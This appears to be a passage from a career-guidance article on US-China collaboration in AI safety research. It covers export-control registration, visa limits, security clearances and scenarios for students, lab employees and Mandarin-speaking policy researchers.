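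The proposal isn't final, but exporters must already register. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the activities that require registration: selling a technology abroad, licensing it, putting it under foreign control, or anything else the commerce ministry later specifies. Researchers can't yet know what that last category will cover. A joint paper on public models looks safe, but lending unreleased weights to a British testing team might not be.

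Some of the listed technologies are safety tools. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, mentions AI systems that find software vulnerabilities and highly accurate detectors of AI-generated media. Akin wrote on 20 November that the range of technologies and activities the rules would cover was still unsettled. A Chinese team with a highly accurate deepfake detector should therefore get advice before sharing it privately with a foreign partner.

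### Visas and who can still move

The United States has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered them generous grants. Even so, for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

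In July the Trump administration announced stricter visa rules for foreign students and Chinese journalists, citing fraud and national security. Legal experts condemned the proposals (Quaggin, 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*). Britain has required security vetting since 2020 for Chinese students who want to take postgraduate courses in AI and other sensitive subjects.

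Senior people can still get around many of these obstacles. Li, an analyst at a Singapore research school quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects students and mid-career engineers to move less while the elite keep travelling. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning know-how that people mostly pick up by working side by side. Safety research has plenty of this know-how. For example, a paper can describe a test for deception, but new testers often learn to recognise a suspicious result by working beside someone who has seen hundreds.

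### A PhD student in alignment in the United States

Suppose an American student is writing a thesis on hidden objectives in AI models. The easiest joint project with a Chinese team would use published tests and open-weight models, so that neither team has to send the other anything secret or pay for access to a closed model. 80,000 Hours suggests several university groups the student could approach, including Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab and an interpretability group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The student should first ask their own university's export control office whether the partner is on any US list.

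A joint project might take several months, much of it spent on video calls at awkward hours. The two teams also need to choose a conference where both get credit, and a decision by the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) may rule out NeurIPS for some Chinese partners. A student who can't find a willing group can try cross-border work for a shorter time through a MATS fellowship.

Co-writing one paper with a Chinese university is unlikely to deter most AI companies from hiring a researcher. Ties to China are more likely to be a problem for government work. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has suggested that a long stay in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get a security clearance. A student who hopes to test models in classified settings should get advice before spending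 a year in Beijing. A remote project carries less risk, though a friendship with a co-author could count as close contact.

A Chinese student at the same American university would worry less about language or finding partners and more about travel. Every trip home to see co-authors could mean applying for a new visa to return. Meeting in Singapore may not help much, because the problem is getting back into the United States.

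### A Chinese national in a Western laboratory

A Chinese citizen on an American company's safety team could be an excellent link between the countries, because they know how a leading developer tests its models and can explain this in Mandarin. But their employer has good reason to worry that they might also disclose confidential information.

The safest work produces something public. With their company's approval, a researcher could publish a safety method, answer Chinese researchers' questions about it, or attend the Singapore exchange as an individual, as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done. 80,000 Hours also suggests advising colleagues on how Chinese readers are likely to interpret the company's announcements, which could prevent misunderstandings without any conversation across the border.

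American companies try to keep users in China off their models, although many gain access through resellers. The companies don't seem to publish rules about what their Chinese staff may discuss with researchers in China. An employee should ask for those rules in writing before the first conversation, because a harmless exchange about testing may look suspicious after a leak.

A researcher's nationality can matter even if they never contact China, because US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*. If a future order covered employees, a Chinese safety researcher could lose access to the model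 they were studying.

Cross-border work is less risky for this person in one respect. They normally can't get an American security clearance without becoming a citizen, so they have no job requiring one to lose in the near future. Returning to China to join a leading developer is the hardest choice to reverse. They might then need permission to travel, and a few years at one of the six accused companies could make American employers reluctant to hire them again. A university post in China would probably leave more options open, although important academics face travel limits too.

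### A Mandarin-speaking policy researcher

Policy researchers who speak Mandarin have the widest choice of cross-border work. They can apply to the Safe AI Forum or Concordia AI, study China at a Western think tank, or help to organise track-two talks. Those who know China better than AI, or the reverse, can start with a reading list on Chinese AI governance compiled by Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues. Some of them also interviewed 15 China specialists about how to do good research. Peking University's Yenching Academy and Tsinghua's Schwarzman College offer scholarships for study in Beijing.

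Researchers who enter this field take a considerable risk with their careers. 80,000 Hours expects the typical person in it to have little impact, because success depends on being in the right position when governments are ready to act. It still recommends the path because there is a small chance of a very large impact and because knowledge of China is useful in many other jobs.

The order in which researchers take jobs matters, because time in China may complicate a later application for an American security clearance, especially if they have worked for an organisation tied to the Chinese government, as most Chinese think tanks are. Yet the US government's Boren Awards list China among the preferred places of study for people who want federal careers, so experience there doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. Someone set on a US government job could ask recruiters there what they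 would accept, then choose a scholarship or a post in Singapore over a job at a state think tank.

Researchers who work in the West can also lose access to China. In March 2021 Beijing sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a leading European research centre, in response to European sanctions on Chinese officials. The people sanctioned could no longer travel to China or do business there. Researchers can't prevent such disputes, but they can keep up contacts in Singapore and learn enough about AI itself to have other work if they can no longer work across the border.
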